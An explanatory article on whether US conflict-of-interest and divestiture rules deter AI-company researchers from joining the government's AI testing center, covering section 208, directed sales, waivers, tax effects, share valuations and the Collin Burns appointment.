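# Do Divestiture Rules Keep Technical Experts Out of Government AI Work?

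## What do US ethics rules require of an expert who owns AI company shares?

US federal ethics law restricts what officials may do when their government work could affect their own finances. The usual remedy is recusal, which means the official stays out of the matters concerned. A stricter remedy is divestiture, which means selling or otherwise giving up the holding that causes the conflict. Both matter for AI policy because the government now tests advanced AI models, and many of the people best able to test them work for the companies that build them. Those companies pay their staff partly in shares, which have risen fast in value. A researcher who moves from such a company to the government body that tests its models may have to sell those shares.

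When an expert has to sell shares, the requirement usually comes from an agency's decision about that particular job. The main conflict-of-interest statute does not mention selling.

### The center and its recruits

The US body most affected is small and has changed its name twice. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards laboratory. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name most writing about it still uses. Its name changed again in the summer or early autumn of 2026. On 21 July the Taiwanese outlet TechNews, in *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026), still used the old name when it reported that the center's director, Chris Fall, had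 resigned after three months. By 12 October Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Under Biden, the leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the US center for AI safety and to follow its testing guidelines. The center gets $10 million a year for this work, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That pays for few staff, and the center needs people who know how frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) behave and fail.

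Most of those people work in industry. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report by the legal research institute LawAI, argues that AI changes so quickly that the people with the most current knowledge are those working at the technological frontier, most of whom are outside government. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security, whereas the government's own teams, including CAISI, are small and overextended. The report is about emergency staffing, but its reasoning also applies to ordinary recruitment, because an evaluator who has helped build or test such a model from the inside already knows things an outsider has to learn. It also lists these experts' equity among the barriers to bringing them in, because few people want to sell their holdings for a short appointment.

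The center's place in government is also changing. Reuters cited a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff now report informally to the White House. This makes little difference to a shareholder because the main conflict-of-interest statute covers the whole executive branch.

### Section 208, element by element

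Ines, a hypothetical evaluator, spent four years at a private AI company and is joining CAISI as a regular full-time employee. She owns shares worth $2 million at the price in the last sale the company arranged for staff, and some stock options, which are rights to buy more shares at a fixed price. Both have vested, meaning they already belong to her. She also had restricted stock units (RSUs), each a promise of one share that the company delivers when the unit vests, usually after the employee has stayed for a set time. She lost her RSUs because they had not vested when she resigned. Her husband works at a second AI company and has RSUs there. CAISI tests models from both companies.

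Ines is subject to section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a federal criminal statute. It makes it a crime for an executive branch official to take part personally and substantially in a particular matter in which the official knowingly has a financial interest. The penalties include fines and imprisonment. The offence doesn't require a bribe or bad motive, so running an honest test would not be a defence for Ines.

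The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) defines what counts as taking part. Ines acts personally if she runs the evaluation herself or actively supervises a junior colleague who does. She acts substantially if her part is significant to the matter, even when someone else makes the final decision. A single approval at a critical step can be enough. Peripheral help does not count as substantial. In one of the worked examples, a personnel specialist who owns $20,000 of stock in a company under investigation does not breach the statute by telling the investigators how many staff they may hire. Almost anything that CAISI would hire Ines to do would count as substantial.

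A particular matter is government business focused on specific people or firms, or on a discrete and identifiable class of them. A regulation that covers only meat-packing companies qualifies, but a safety rule for every employer in the country does not. An evaluation of one named model is a particular matter. A testing standard aimed at the handful of companies that build frontier models probably is too, because they form a narrower class than meat packers. Ines could still work on broad policy, such as the use of AI across the whole economy, but model evaluators don't do that work.

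Finally, the matter must have a direct and predictable effect on the financial interest. "Direct" means a close causal link between what the government does and the gain or loss, and "predictable" means a real possibility as opposed to a speculative one. The size of the gain or loss is irrelevant. Nor can Ines argue that a test would leave the share price where it was. The Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024), in its guide to assets, treats an effect on the company's financial interests as an effect on every shareholder's. (The office, OGE for short, writes and interprets the executive branch's ethics rules.)

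This element is the part of section 208 most likely to leave room for argument at CAISI. A finding that a model gives real help to weapon builders could delay a release or lose the company a government contract, and the test requires only a real possibility of such an effect. One could still argue that an evaluation has no predictable consequence for the company, because companies submit to testing voluntarily and the center had stopped publishing its findings by November 2026, as ABC News reported. That argument is weak, and few ethics officials would advise a new colleague to risk prosecution on it.

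It is less clear whether the rules cover tests of a rival's model. A bad result for the rival might help the company whose shares Ines owns, but the effect on those shares is less direct and may be too speculative to count. The answer would depend largely on how directly the two companies compete and on what the government does with the result.

#### Whose interests count

Section 208 also covers the interests of the official's spouse, minor children and general partners, any organization the official serves as an employee or director, and any organization with which the official is negotiating a future job.

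If Ines's husband drew only a salary, section 208 would require her to stay out of matters affecting his job, pay and benefits, and little else. But he also has RSUs, and the guide to corporate employment in the Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024) treats a spouse's equity as if the official owned it. Ines therefore has a conflict over her husband's company as well as her own former one.

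An employer's interests also count as the expert's own. Had Ines taken unpaid leave instead of resigning, she would still be her company's employee, so its interests would count as hers even if she owned none of its stock. If she resigned but began negotiating to return in her second year, the conflict would resume the day the talks began.

#### Vested and unvested equity

OGE treats RSUs and options as a potential conflict from the time the employee receives them, even though unvested equity may never arrive. The conflict ends if the employee forfeits them. Ines's lapsed RSUs are therefore no longer a problem, because she can gain nothing from them. Her husband still holds unvested units, which do create a potential conflict, and he cannot sell them to remove it.

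Some employers might offer to vest a departing employee's units early so that she can sell them and enter government without a conflict, but ethics officials scrutinize such offers. Early vesting after she takes office could be an illegal supplement to her federal salary. A benefit of more than $10,000, whenever she receives it, may count as a special payment that bars her from matters involving her former employer for two years. Early vesting is safest when the company already has a written policy of offering it to employees who leave for all kinds of reasons, and treats those who enter government no better than the rest. Equity that has already vested causes fewer problems. The company may pay it out sooner than planned because the employee was already entitled to it and only the payment date changes.

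Even selling all her shares would not let Ines start work on her old employer's models immediately. Under a separate rule on impartiality, she has a "covered relationship" with the company for a year after leaving it. During that year, she needs the agency's authorization to work on a matter if the company is a party to it and a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality. The agency can lift this restriction whether or not she sells her shares.

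### When recusal gives way to a sale

The criminal statute, section 208, does not require Ines to sell; she could keep all $2 million and recuse herself. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch* divides the federal system into disqualification, disclosure and divestiture, and section 208 is a disqualification rule. The Code of Federal Regulations expressly allows employees to hold any financial interest that no rule specifically prohibits, provided that they stay out of matters affecting it.

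An agency stock ban is one way that freedom can end. Under section 2635.403 of the ethics regulations (eCFR, *Prohibited financial interests*, as of July 2026), an agency may forbid its staff to hold a class of investments if such holdings would lead a reasonable person to doubt the agency's impartiality. The typical case is a regulator that bars its employees from owning stock in the firms it regulates. The ban can extend to spouses and minor children if the agency shows a good reason. No statute imposes such a ban across the whole government.

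Commerce and NIST probably do not ban employees from owning AI shares, though the evidence is indirect. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Disqualifications Based on Financial Holdings* (2019) is a chart that tells employees which matters to avoid if they own stock or options, which suggests that they are allowed to own them. The department's advice to recruits supports the same inference. More recently, PolicyRisk's *Commerce Ditches Duplicate Employee Rules for Simpler Conduct* (2026), an automated digest, reported that Commerce removed old conduct rules in January 2026 because government-wide rules already covered the same ground. A narrower restriction could still apply to some category of NIST staff. But if there is no ban, a sale of shares by an expert at CAISI would result from a decision about that individual.

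Such a decision, called a directed divestiture, is the route that matters most for an evaluator. Under the same regulation, an agency may order an employee to give up a holding on either of two grounds. The holding may force her to recuse herself from matters so central to her duties that she could not properly do the job, or her recusal may hurt the agency's work because no colleague can readily take her place. The regulation's example is an Air Force employee who owns $33,778 of stock in an aircraft engine maker and is up for promotion to a post developing a new fighter. The Air Force can make selling the stock a condition of getting the post.

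Ines's position is much like his. If CAISI hires her to evaluate frontier models but she has to avoid her old company's models, her husband's company's models and any standard that applies to both, little of the job may be left. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *2018 Summary of Ethics Rules for Prospective Employees* (2018) warns recruits that a disqualification can be so wide that the person cannot perform effectively. The second ground may apply too, since a center of CAISI's size has few substitutes. She would probably hear about this before her first day, as a condition of the offer.

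Still, the regulation allows the agency to make an employee sell shares but doesn't require it to. CAISI could assign Ines to models from other companies, or to test methods that don't involve a specific company, and let her keep her shares. Two agencies could treat the same holding differently, and one agency could treat two recruits differently. This is a reason to be cautious about any claim that "the law" makes AI researchers sell.

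Once an agency directs an employee to sell an asset, she has a reasonable period to do so, which may not exceed 90 days except in cases of unusual hardship. The agency must consider how easily the asset can be sold when it sets that period. The employee must continue to recuse herself until the sale is complete. Ninety days is ample for selling shares in a listed company, but shares in a private company may have no lawful buyer in that time, in which case Ines would have to rely on the hardship exception. U.S. Department of Commerce employees who divest may not acquire substantially similar assets while they work there, including securities of other companies in the same sector, according to the department's *2022 Summary of Ethics Rules for Prospective Employees* (2022).

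Senior appointees reach the same result through ethics agreements. A nominee for a post that needs Senate confirmation signs a set of written promises about what to sell and what to avoid, and normally has about three months to fulfil them. These agreements attract most of the press coverage of divestiture, but they do not apply to an evaluator of Ines's rank.

### Small holdings

Congress allowed OGE to exempt interests too small to sway anyone, and OGE has done so with fixed dollar limits:

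- For a matter involving specific parties, such as a test of one company's model, an official may hold up to $15,000 of stock in the companies affected.
- If the matter affects a company that is not a party to it, the limit is $25,000.
- For a matter that affects a whole class, such as an industry standard, the limits are $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 across all the companies affected.

The holdings of a spouse and minor children count toward these totals. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the first limit from $5,000 to $15,000. It has not changed since, so inflation has reduced its real value. Holdings in diversified mutual funds are exempt whatever their size, and holdings in funds that concentrate on one sector are exempt up to $50,000.

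The exemptions cover only publicly traded stock, meaning stock that is registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission and trades on an American exchange. OGE says that unlisted shares do not qualify "regardless of their value", so the exemptions don't help people who hold shares in private AI companies. Until Ines's old company lists, even one share worth $200 would disqualify her from testing its models, just as her $2 million in shares does.

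A stock market listing would not help her much either. Her shares would become eligible for an exemption, but their value would be far above its limit. Her options would still not be exempt, because OGE does not count options or RSUs as securities until they have turned into actual stock. A listing would help people with very little stock, such as a former intern with a few thousand dollars of shares. A Google researcher's shares are already eligible because Google's parent company is listed, but several years of stock awards will usually have put them over the limit.

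### Waivers and certificates of divestiture

An official with a disqualifying interest can ask for a waiver, which is written permission to work on a matter despite that interest. The U.S. Code provides for two kinds. Any employee can request the first. Ines would describe the matter and fully disclose her holding to the official responsible for her appointment. Before she started work, that official would have to find in writing that the interest was not so substantial as to be likely to affect the integrity of her services. The second kind is only for special government employees (SGEs) who sit on a federal advisory committee. SGEs are temporary appointees expected to serve no more than 130 days in any 365. The appointing official may grant them a waiver by certifying that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. Members of the public can request copies of both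 kinds of waiver.

A rare skill can justify accepting a large stake under the second test, but the first depends on how substantial the stake is, and $2 million is substantial for anyone on a federal salary. An agency could reasonably waive the conflict of the former intern with a few private shares, which would make up for the missing exemption. It would have a much harder time justifying a waiver for Ines, even if it badly wanted to hire her.

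An expert who sells shares at a profit normally owes capital gains tax for that year, but a certificate of divestiture can postpone it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) lets eligible officials defer the gain if they obtain a certificate from the Office of Government Ethics before selling. Regular executive branch employees qualify if the sale is reasonably necessary to comply with the conflict rules, and so do a spouse and minor or dependent children whose holdings cause the conflict. Special government employees do not qualify. The seller must reinvest the proceeds in US government obligations or diversified investment funds within 60 days.

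### Which rules bind which appointment

Ines is a regular employee, but an agency could instead appoint her as a special government employee (SGE). Section 208 expressly covers SGEs, so a short appointment would not exempt her from it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *2022 Summary of Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees* also applies to SGEs the general principle that employees must not have financial interests that conflict with their duties. SGEs are, however, exempt from section 209, which bans outside pay for government work. A March 2026 Justice Department opinion addressed section 209 in relation to restricted stock units (RSUs) that vest during government service.

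The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets federal agencies borrow staff, called detailees, from universities, nonprofits and other eligible bodies. The Act treats detailees as employees of the host agency for section 208 and the conduct rules, even if their home institution still pays them. Companies cannot lend staff this way, as LawAI points out, but a detailee may well own company shares from an earlier job.

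Section 208 applies to officers and employees but not to true contractors, so the agency has to deal with a contractor's conflicts through the terms of the contract. But if CAISI supervised Ines day to day like a member of staff, the law might treat her as an employee whatever her contract said.

| Appointment | Section 208 | Directed sale | Waiver | Certificate of divestiture | Section 209 ban on outside pay |
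|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular employee | Applies | Possible | If the interest is not too substantial | Available | Applies |
| SGE | Applies | Possible | Same test; on an advisory committee, also if need outweighs the conflict | Not available | Does not apply |
| IPA detailee | Applies | Possible | Same test as for a regular employee | Probably available | Applies, but the home institution may pay the salary |
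| Contractor | Does not apply | Only if the contract provides for it | Not needed | Not available | Does not apply |

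## How much can a forced sale cost a researcher?

Researchers who leave an AI company for the government can lose money in three ways, and divestiture causes only one of them. When they have to sell their vested shares, they miss any later gains. They lose their unvested shares because they resigned. They also usually take a pay cut, which federal pay ceilings make hard to avoid. People who talk about someone "giving up millions" for public service tend to add these losses together.

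Comparing a government job with a university job can separate the cost of divestiture from the other costs of leaving a company. Theo, another hypothetical researcher, has $4 million in vested shares at an AI company. If he stayed, another $1 million of RSUs would vest each year, and he earns $200,000 a year more than the government would pay him. Leaving for two years would cost him $2 million of RSUs at today's price and $400,000 of pay. He would lose the same $2.4 million by taking a university job at the government's salary. But he could keep his $4 million in shares at the university and might have to sell them to work at CAISI, so the cost of divestiture is whatever he loses by selling them.

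Losses on vested options can come from either resigning or divestiture. Many companies give departing staff only about three months to exercise their options, which means paying the fixed price and often a tax bill too. If Theo can't raise the money and his options lapse, the loss comes from resigning, but if he exercises them and the agency then makes him sell the shares, the growth he misses is a cost of divestiture.

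A forced sale also costs him little on shares he was about to sell anyway. If he had planned to sell half of them next year to buy a house, he misses one year's growth on that half.

*Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) put the combined equity of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. Early employees probably hold far more than recent ones. Theo's $4 million is less than a tenth of the average.

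### What the shares have been worth

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $157 billion (October) | About $18 billion (early in the year) |
| March 2025 | $300 billion | $61.5 billion |
| September–October 2025 | $500 billion | $183 billion |
| February–March 2026 | $852 billion | $350 billion |
| May 2026 | – | $965 billion |
| July 2026 (private trades) | $908 billion | $1.2 trillion |
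| November–December 2026 | $1.25 trillion (sought) | $1.11 trillion (at the listing price) |

These valuations overstate employees' gains, because a company's valuation also rises when it issues new shares for cash. OpenAI's March 2026 valuation included $122 billion that investors had newly committed, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). Existing shares were therefore worth about $730 billion. The company's valuation had risen by 70% since October 2025, but an employee's shares had risen by at most 46%.

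Employees of a private company cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange, so most wait for a tender offer, an arranged sale in which they may sell some shares at a set price. OpenAI held one in late 2024 at $210 a share. Current employees could each sell up to $10 million, but OpenAI assured former employees of only $2 million (Fortune, 2024). Theo would have become a former employee when he joined the government, so he could have counted on selling only half of his $4 million stake. How much of the rest he could sell would have depended on how many other people took part.

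In the next large sale, in October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of stock to investors including Thrive Capital and SoftBank, according to Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports that more than 600 people took part, and that about 75 of them sold the maximum, which OpenAI had raised from $10 million to $30 million. It also reports that sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years, so recent hires could not sell any.

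Anthropic was arranging its own tender offer in February 2026, at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). The valuation had risen quickly. The website Your AI Reference (2026) still gave it as $183 billion in December 2025, the figure from a funding round that September.

#### Where the listings stand

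Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Most of its staff still cannot sell most of their shares because of a lock-up, an agreement that stops existing holders from selling for a set period after a listing.

The lock-up ends in stages. On the first day of trading, current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could together sell up to 10% of their combined holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists the later releases, which also cover other holders. Between 303 million and 353 million shares are released on each of four dates: 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February. Another 1.7 billion are released just after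 the company publishes its 2026 results, and the rest over the following year.

By 2 February, about 1.6 billion of the 15.5 billion shares under lock-up, roughly a tenth, will have become available to sell. Suppose Theo had left Anthropic and, on the day of the listing, his agency had told him to sell everything within the usual 90 days. Unless his terms were much better than the average holder's, he would still have had most of his shares at the deadline and would have needed the hardship exception.

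OpenAI's staff will have to wait longer for a listing. The company announced in June that it had filed for one, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO* (2026), but it has since moved the date to the first half of 2027. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it is now seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) attributes the change to weaker investor interest than the company had expected.

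### A worked example

Suppose Theo can sell his $4 million of shares. He takes the CAISI job, sells them at once, and puts the money into diversified funds that return 7% a year. After two years he has $4 million × 1.07², or $4.58 million, before tax.

If he had kept the shares and the company had doubled in value, he would have $8 million, so the sale has cost him $3.42 million. If the company's value is flat, he would have $4 million, and he is $580,000 better off for having sold. If it halves, he would have $2 million, and the sale has saved him $2.58 million. (These outcomes are for the price of a share, leaving aside any new shares the company issues.)

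A sale costs Theo money only if his shares would have grown faster than whatever he buys instead. If the replacement investment returns r a year for n years, the break-even gain on the shares is (1 + r)ⁿ − 1, or 14.5% at 7% for two years. The dollar figures scale with the holding, so for Ines, who has $2 million, they are half as large as Theo's.

Tax changes the amounts but not the overall pattern. Assume that Theo paid almost nothing for his shares, so nearly all of the $4 million is taxable gain, and that he has held them for more than a year. The top federal rate on such a gain is 23.8%, a 20% capital gains tax plus a 3.8% tax on investment income. Assume also that he cashes in everything at the end of the two years, whichever choice he made.

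| Theo's choice | Before tax | After federal tax |
|---|---|---|
| Sells with a certificate of divestiture | $4.58 million | $3.49 million |
| Sells without a certificate | $4.58 million | $3.38 million |
| Keeps the shares, and the company doubles | $8.00 million | $6.10 million |
| Keeps the shares, and the company is flat | $4.00 million | $3.05 million |
| Keeps the shares, and the company halves | $2.00 million | $1.52 million |

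Without a certificate, Theo owes $952,000 in tax for the year of the sale and has $3.05 million left to invest. (The $4.58 million in the table ignores this tax.) With a certificate, he invests the whole $4 million and pays the tax when he sells the funds two years later. He gains only the return on the $952,000 over those two years, which is about $105,000 after tax.

The certificate is worth more to him the longer he leaves the money in the funds, reaching about $700,000 if he leaves it there for ten years. But it doesn't compensate him for the growth he misses by selling. If the company doubles during his two years of service, the sale costs him $2.71 million after tax without a certificate and $2.61 million with one.

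The certificate also raises the amount Theo's shares have to gain before the sale costs him anything, from 11% to 14.5%. The break-even point is lower without a certificate because selling then triggers tax that he could have postponed by keeping the shares. The 11% is 14.5% multiplied by 76.2%, the portion of each dollar of gain he keeps after tax.

His actual tax bill could differ considerably from these figures. If his shares came from RSUs, he already paid income tax on their value when the company delivered them, and only the growth since then counts as a capital gain. Shares delivered last month might have no gain, in which case selling them would trigger no tax and a certificate would be useless. But a Californian who sells before moving to Washington could also owe the state up to 13.3% of the gain.

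Both companies' stock has recently done far better than doubling in two years. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion around the time of its 2024 tender offer, and the company is now seeking a valuation eight times as high. Even if new shares have diluted that growth by a third, $4 million of stock sold then would be worth about $21 million today at the price OpenAI is asking. The same $4 million invested in funds returning 7% a year would be worth $4.6 million. A researcher who sold in 2024 to take a government job could reasonably feel that the move had cost him about $16 million.

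That growth is a poor basis for a forecast, though. OpenAI and Anthropic are the AI start-ups that succeeded most, and staff at less successful ones would have gained by selling early. Another eightfold increase would also raise OpenAI's valuation from $1.25 trillion to $10 trillion.

### Is a sale at a fair price a loss at all?

An economist might object that Theo loses nothing by selling, because the price of his shares already reflects the chances that the company will double or halve in value. If the price is fair, $4 million in cash is worth as much as the shares, so Theo has no reason to expect to end up poorer, though he could miss a large gain or avoid a large loss.

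Theo may even come out ahead, because the sale removes a concentrated risk. Most of his wealth is in one company, and his future earnings depend on the same industry. Investors can avoid the risks specific to one company by owning shares in many, so they can't expect a higher return for bearing those risks. A financial adviser would probably tell him to sell a large part of his holding even if no ethics rule required it.

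Anthropic's first two weeks on the stock market show how large the risk is. The shares opened at $111.50, according to MarketWatch, above the offer price of $83. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports that they fell as low as $73.85 the next week and then recovered. By 3 December they had reached $119.68, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). A holding worth $4 million at the offer price would have been worth $3.56 million at the lowest of these prices and $5.77 million at the highest. Someone with a deadline to sell could do very well or very badly depending on the date, and could not have known in advance which it would be.

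Suppose the share price will either double or halve over the two years. On average, keeping the shares beats selling them only if the chance of doubling is above 43%. This calculation treats every dollar as equally valuable, but most people don't value money that way. If the shares are all the wealth Theo has, and halving it would hurt him as much as doubling it would please him, he should prefer to keep them only if the chance of doubling is above about 60%.

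The objection is sound as a point about expected value wherever shares trade freely. It is therefore strongest for Google researchers, whose parent company has been listed for years, and it will apply to Anthropic's staff as their lock-up ends. There are four replies, each for a different group.

#### Private knowledge and optimism

Theo may not accept that the price is fair. He has used models that the public hasn't seen and may know that they are better than investors think. If he is right, the market is underpricing his shares and a forced sale costs him money. Commerce's ban on buying similar assets also stops him from making up the loss elsewhere.

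He may also be too optimistic about his employer, in which case the loss is imaginary. A researcher who is sure that his shares will double will see the job as costing him $3.4 million and may turn it down even if he is wrong. But whether he is wrong does matter for what the government should do, because taxpayers have little reason to compensate people for gains they only hoped for.

There is some evidence that employees are reluctant to sell. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*, reported that brokers saw almost no sellers of Anthropic shares in July 2026. But a stock market listing was already expected, and staff may just have been waiting for it. OpenAI staff, by contrast, sold $6.6 billion of their stock in October 2025. This reply depends on what the shareholder believes, so it could apply to anyone with vested shares, at a listed company or a private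 one. It is strongest for people who expect very rapid AI progress, who are probably common among the researchers CAISI would like to hire.

#### Discounts on private sales

Recent trading in the two largest private AI companies gives little support to the argument that a private sale can fetch less than a fair price because there are few buyers and they know the seller is in a hurry. In July 2026, according to Dina, private trades valued Anthropic at $1.2 trillion, 24% above its May funding round. OpenAI traded at $908 billion, about 7% above its March valuation. Anyone who could sell Anthropic shares in July got a good price, since the company's own offering in November valued it lower, at about $1.11 trillion.

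A fair price for a private company is harder to determine. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors offered OpenAI money in September at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, when the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. If the company was right, a researcher who sold shares worth $4 million at the investors' price would have received only $3.2 million. OpenAI has since lowered its target to $1.25 trillion, which suggests that the investors were closer. The reply is more persuasive for people at smaller private companies, where a forced seller may find only one buyer.

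#### Limits on transfer

A researcher may be unable to sell shares in a private company even at a fair price, because these companies usually restrict transfers. OpenAI's tender offers of 2024 and 2025 were most of a year apart, so a 90-day period to divest could easily fall between two such offers. Even in a tender offer, per-person limits and the minimum holding period may prevent a former employee from selling his whole stake.

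Researchers may also be unable to sell listed shares even after a lock-up ends. US securities law generally forbids people to trade a company's shares while they know important facts about it that the public doesn't. Someone who has just left Anthropic with knowledge of an unreleased model might have to wait until the company announces it before selling.

When transfer limits prevent a researcher from selling, he keeps his shares and any growth in their value, but he also keeps the conflict of interest, and the agency may decide that it can't use him. The limits are therefore a good explanation of why an agency might fail to hire someone, but not of why that person would lose money. They affect nearly everyone at OpenAI and the smaller private companies, and for now most of Anthropic's staff.

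#### Lost tax benefits

Even at a fair price, a sale can make a researcher owe tax sooner or lose a tax break. A certificate of divestiture usually lets the seller defer the tax, but it doesn't help special government employees or anyone who sells before entering government. A recruit whose agency requires a sale before the first day could therefore lose the deferral.

The small business stock exclusion is a more valuable tax break, though few people at the largest AI companies have it. It lets holders of a small company's stock avoid federal tax on some or all of their gain. They must hold stock issued up to 4 July 2025 for more than five years. For later stock, half of the gain is exempt after three years, three quarters after four, and all of it after five. A founder who had to sell $4 million of the older stock after four years could lose a tax saving of $952,000. The certificate wouldn't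 restore that saving, because it only postpones tax that the founder would otherwise never have owed. Another rule may help by letting the founder postpone the tax if they move the money into a different qualifying company within 60 days.

The exclusion applies only to stock issued while the company's gross assets were below a ceiling, which was $50 million for the older stock and is now $75 million. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round in 2021, so only its earliest staff could qualify. The reply applies mostly to founders and early employees of young start-ups, some of whom do have the skills CAISI needs.

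Option holders can lose a tax break if they have to sell early. Many start-ups grant incentive stock options, which let an employee pay capital gains rates on the whole profit instead of the higher rates on wages. To qualify, the employee must keep the shares for more than a year after exercising the option and more than two years after receiving it. If Theo's $4 million came from options he exercised when he resigned, an immediate sale would break the one-year rule. At top federal rates, his tax would rise from $952,000 to about $1.48 million.

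Congress has largely fixed this for regular federal employees. Section 421(d) of the tax code treats a sale under a certificate of divestiture as meeting the holding periods, so Theo would keep the lower rate and postpone the tax. He would lose both benefits if he sold the shares the week before he started.

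## What does AI hiring itself show?

AI hiring offers little direct evidence on whether researchers turn down government jobs to keep their shares. The evidence consists of one substantial study, on emergency staffing, and a few individual careers. The study predicts that experts will be unwilling to sell, but it doesn't count people who refused. The most relevant individual, Collin Burns, reportedly gave up shares for a government job and then lost the job within days.

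### The claim in its strongest form

The claim that divestiture rules keep technical experts out of government AI work requires only that some qualified people would accept everything else about a job at CAISI, including the salary, but turn it down because they would have to sell their shares. It can be true even if other AI researchers would sell theirs and low pay deters more people than divestiture does.

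Those people are probably among the most experienced. A researcher who joined a frontier company last year has few vested shares to sell and may depend on a salary, but salary may hardly matter to someone who joined much earlier. Two years in government would cost Theo $400,000 in pay, which is less than 1% of the average Anthropic employee's holding of about $44 million. Someone with that much stock would care more about whether it grew slightly faster than the funds that replaced it. Raising CAISI's salaries would do little to attract this person, but letting them keep their shares might attract them.

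Wealth can also weaken the deterrent. Someone who sells $44 million of stock is still very rich after tax and may not much mind missing out on another $44 million. The size of people's holdings can't show how many of them feel that way.

### What the surge study found

*Building AI Surge Capacity* makes the fullest case that conflict-of-interest rules keep AI experts out of government. O'Brien, Williams and colleagues wrote the November 2025 study for three research groups: LawAI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Cambridge ERA. It lists conflict-of-interest rules as one of four major barriers, along with security clearances, agencies' limited capacity to hire, and the clashing incentives of government, employers and experts. It describes the conflict rules as a steep barrier, particularly for people in the private sector.

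The researchers interviewed current and former US officials who had worked on AI policy and national security, consulted experts outside government, and read public documents. They considered only US citizens, because emergency work would often need a security clearance. They also compared the government's hiring powers using a fixed set of questions, including whether each power offers any relief from the conflict rules. The three powers they thought most useful offer essentially none.

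This method works well for finding out how federal hiring operates. An official who has waited months for a colleague's clearance can describe the delay from experience, but probably can't explain why a researcher at OpenAI never applied. LawAI places the reasons that AI experts avoid government outside the study's scope. It suggests a few in passing (freedom to choose research, faster decisions, the wish to work on frontier models, and pay), but doesn't mention having to sell shares.

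The study predicts that people "would likely be loath to divest any holdings" for emergency appointments because the appointments are short. It cites no interviewee for this prediction, though its discussion of clearances repeatedly draws on interviews with experts. It also doesn't report how many people agencies approached, or how many refused a post rather than sell their shares.

The prediction is still plausible, because a shorter job doesn't make selling the shares less costly. If Theo's old company doubles in value over two years, he misses the same $3.42 million whether he works for the government for two years or three weeks, unless he can buy the shares back when he leaves. That comes to about $7,000 per working day for the two-year job and about $230,000 for the three-week one. Google shares are easy to buy back, but shares in a private company are hard to buy back, and the company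 may not allow outsiders to buy them at all.

For the same reason, the prediction is weaker evidence about CAISI's regular posts, which can last for years. The emergency experts in the study would also stay employed by their companies, so selling all their shares would not end their conflict of interest under section 208.

LawAI expects doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers to be easier to hire, partly because they don't yet have equity that would create a conflict. If so, CAISI should find it easier to hire from universities than from AI companies. But low pay would produce the same pattern, since a government salary is a raise for most students and a large cut for most company researchers. Comparing the two groups therefore wouldn't show whether equity or pay caused the difference.

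### Collin Burns

Burns is the closest thing to a test case, because he worked at a frontier AI company and still agreed to join CAISI. The government technology site MeriTalk reported that he had been a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, where his LinkedIn profile shows him starting in December 2024. The Commerce Department chose him in April 2026 to direct the center.

Burns lost the post almost immediately, and officials have given conflicting accounts of how. The account closest to the department's appears in a Daily Signal article, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), which cited people familiar with the matter who said that Commerce selected Chris Fall while Burns was still in onboarding. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The article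 originally said that Burns would leave CAISI, and it now has a note at the end about the change.

Other reports describe a dismissal. Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, wrote that Burns lost the job after days and that unnamed administration officials told reporters they had not known about his appointment. MeriTalk, summarizing a Washington Post report, added that officials asked him to resign and that his removal came after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in a dispute with the company, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

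The accounts may not conflict on timing, since a new director could be in the post and still be going through onboarding. They differ more on who made the decision and why. Commerce presented it as the department's own choice, while the Post's report points to the White House. The question was still unresolved in August, when Representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to Commerce about reports that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, and asked for answers by 1 September. None of these accounts attributes Burns's removal to his shares or to an ethics rule.

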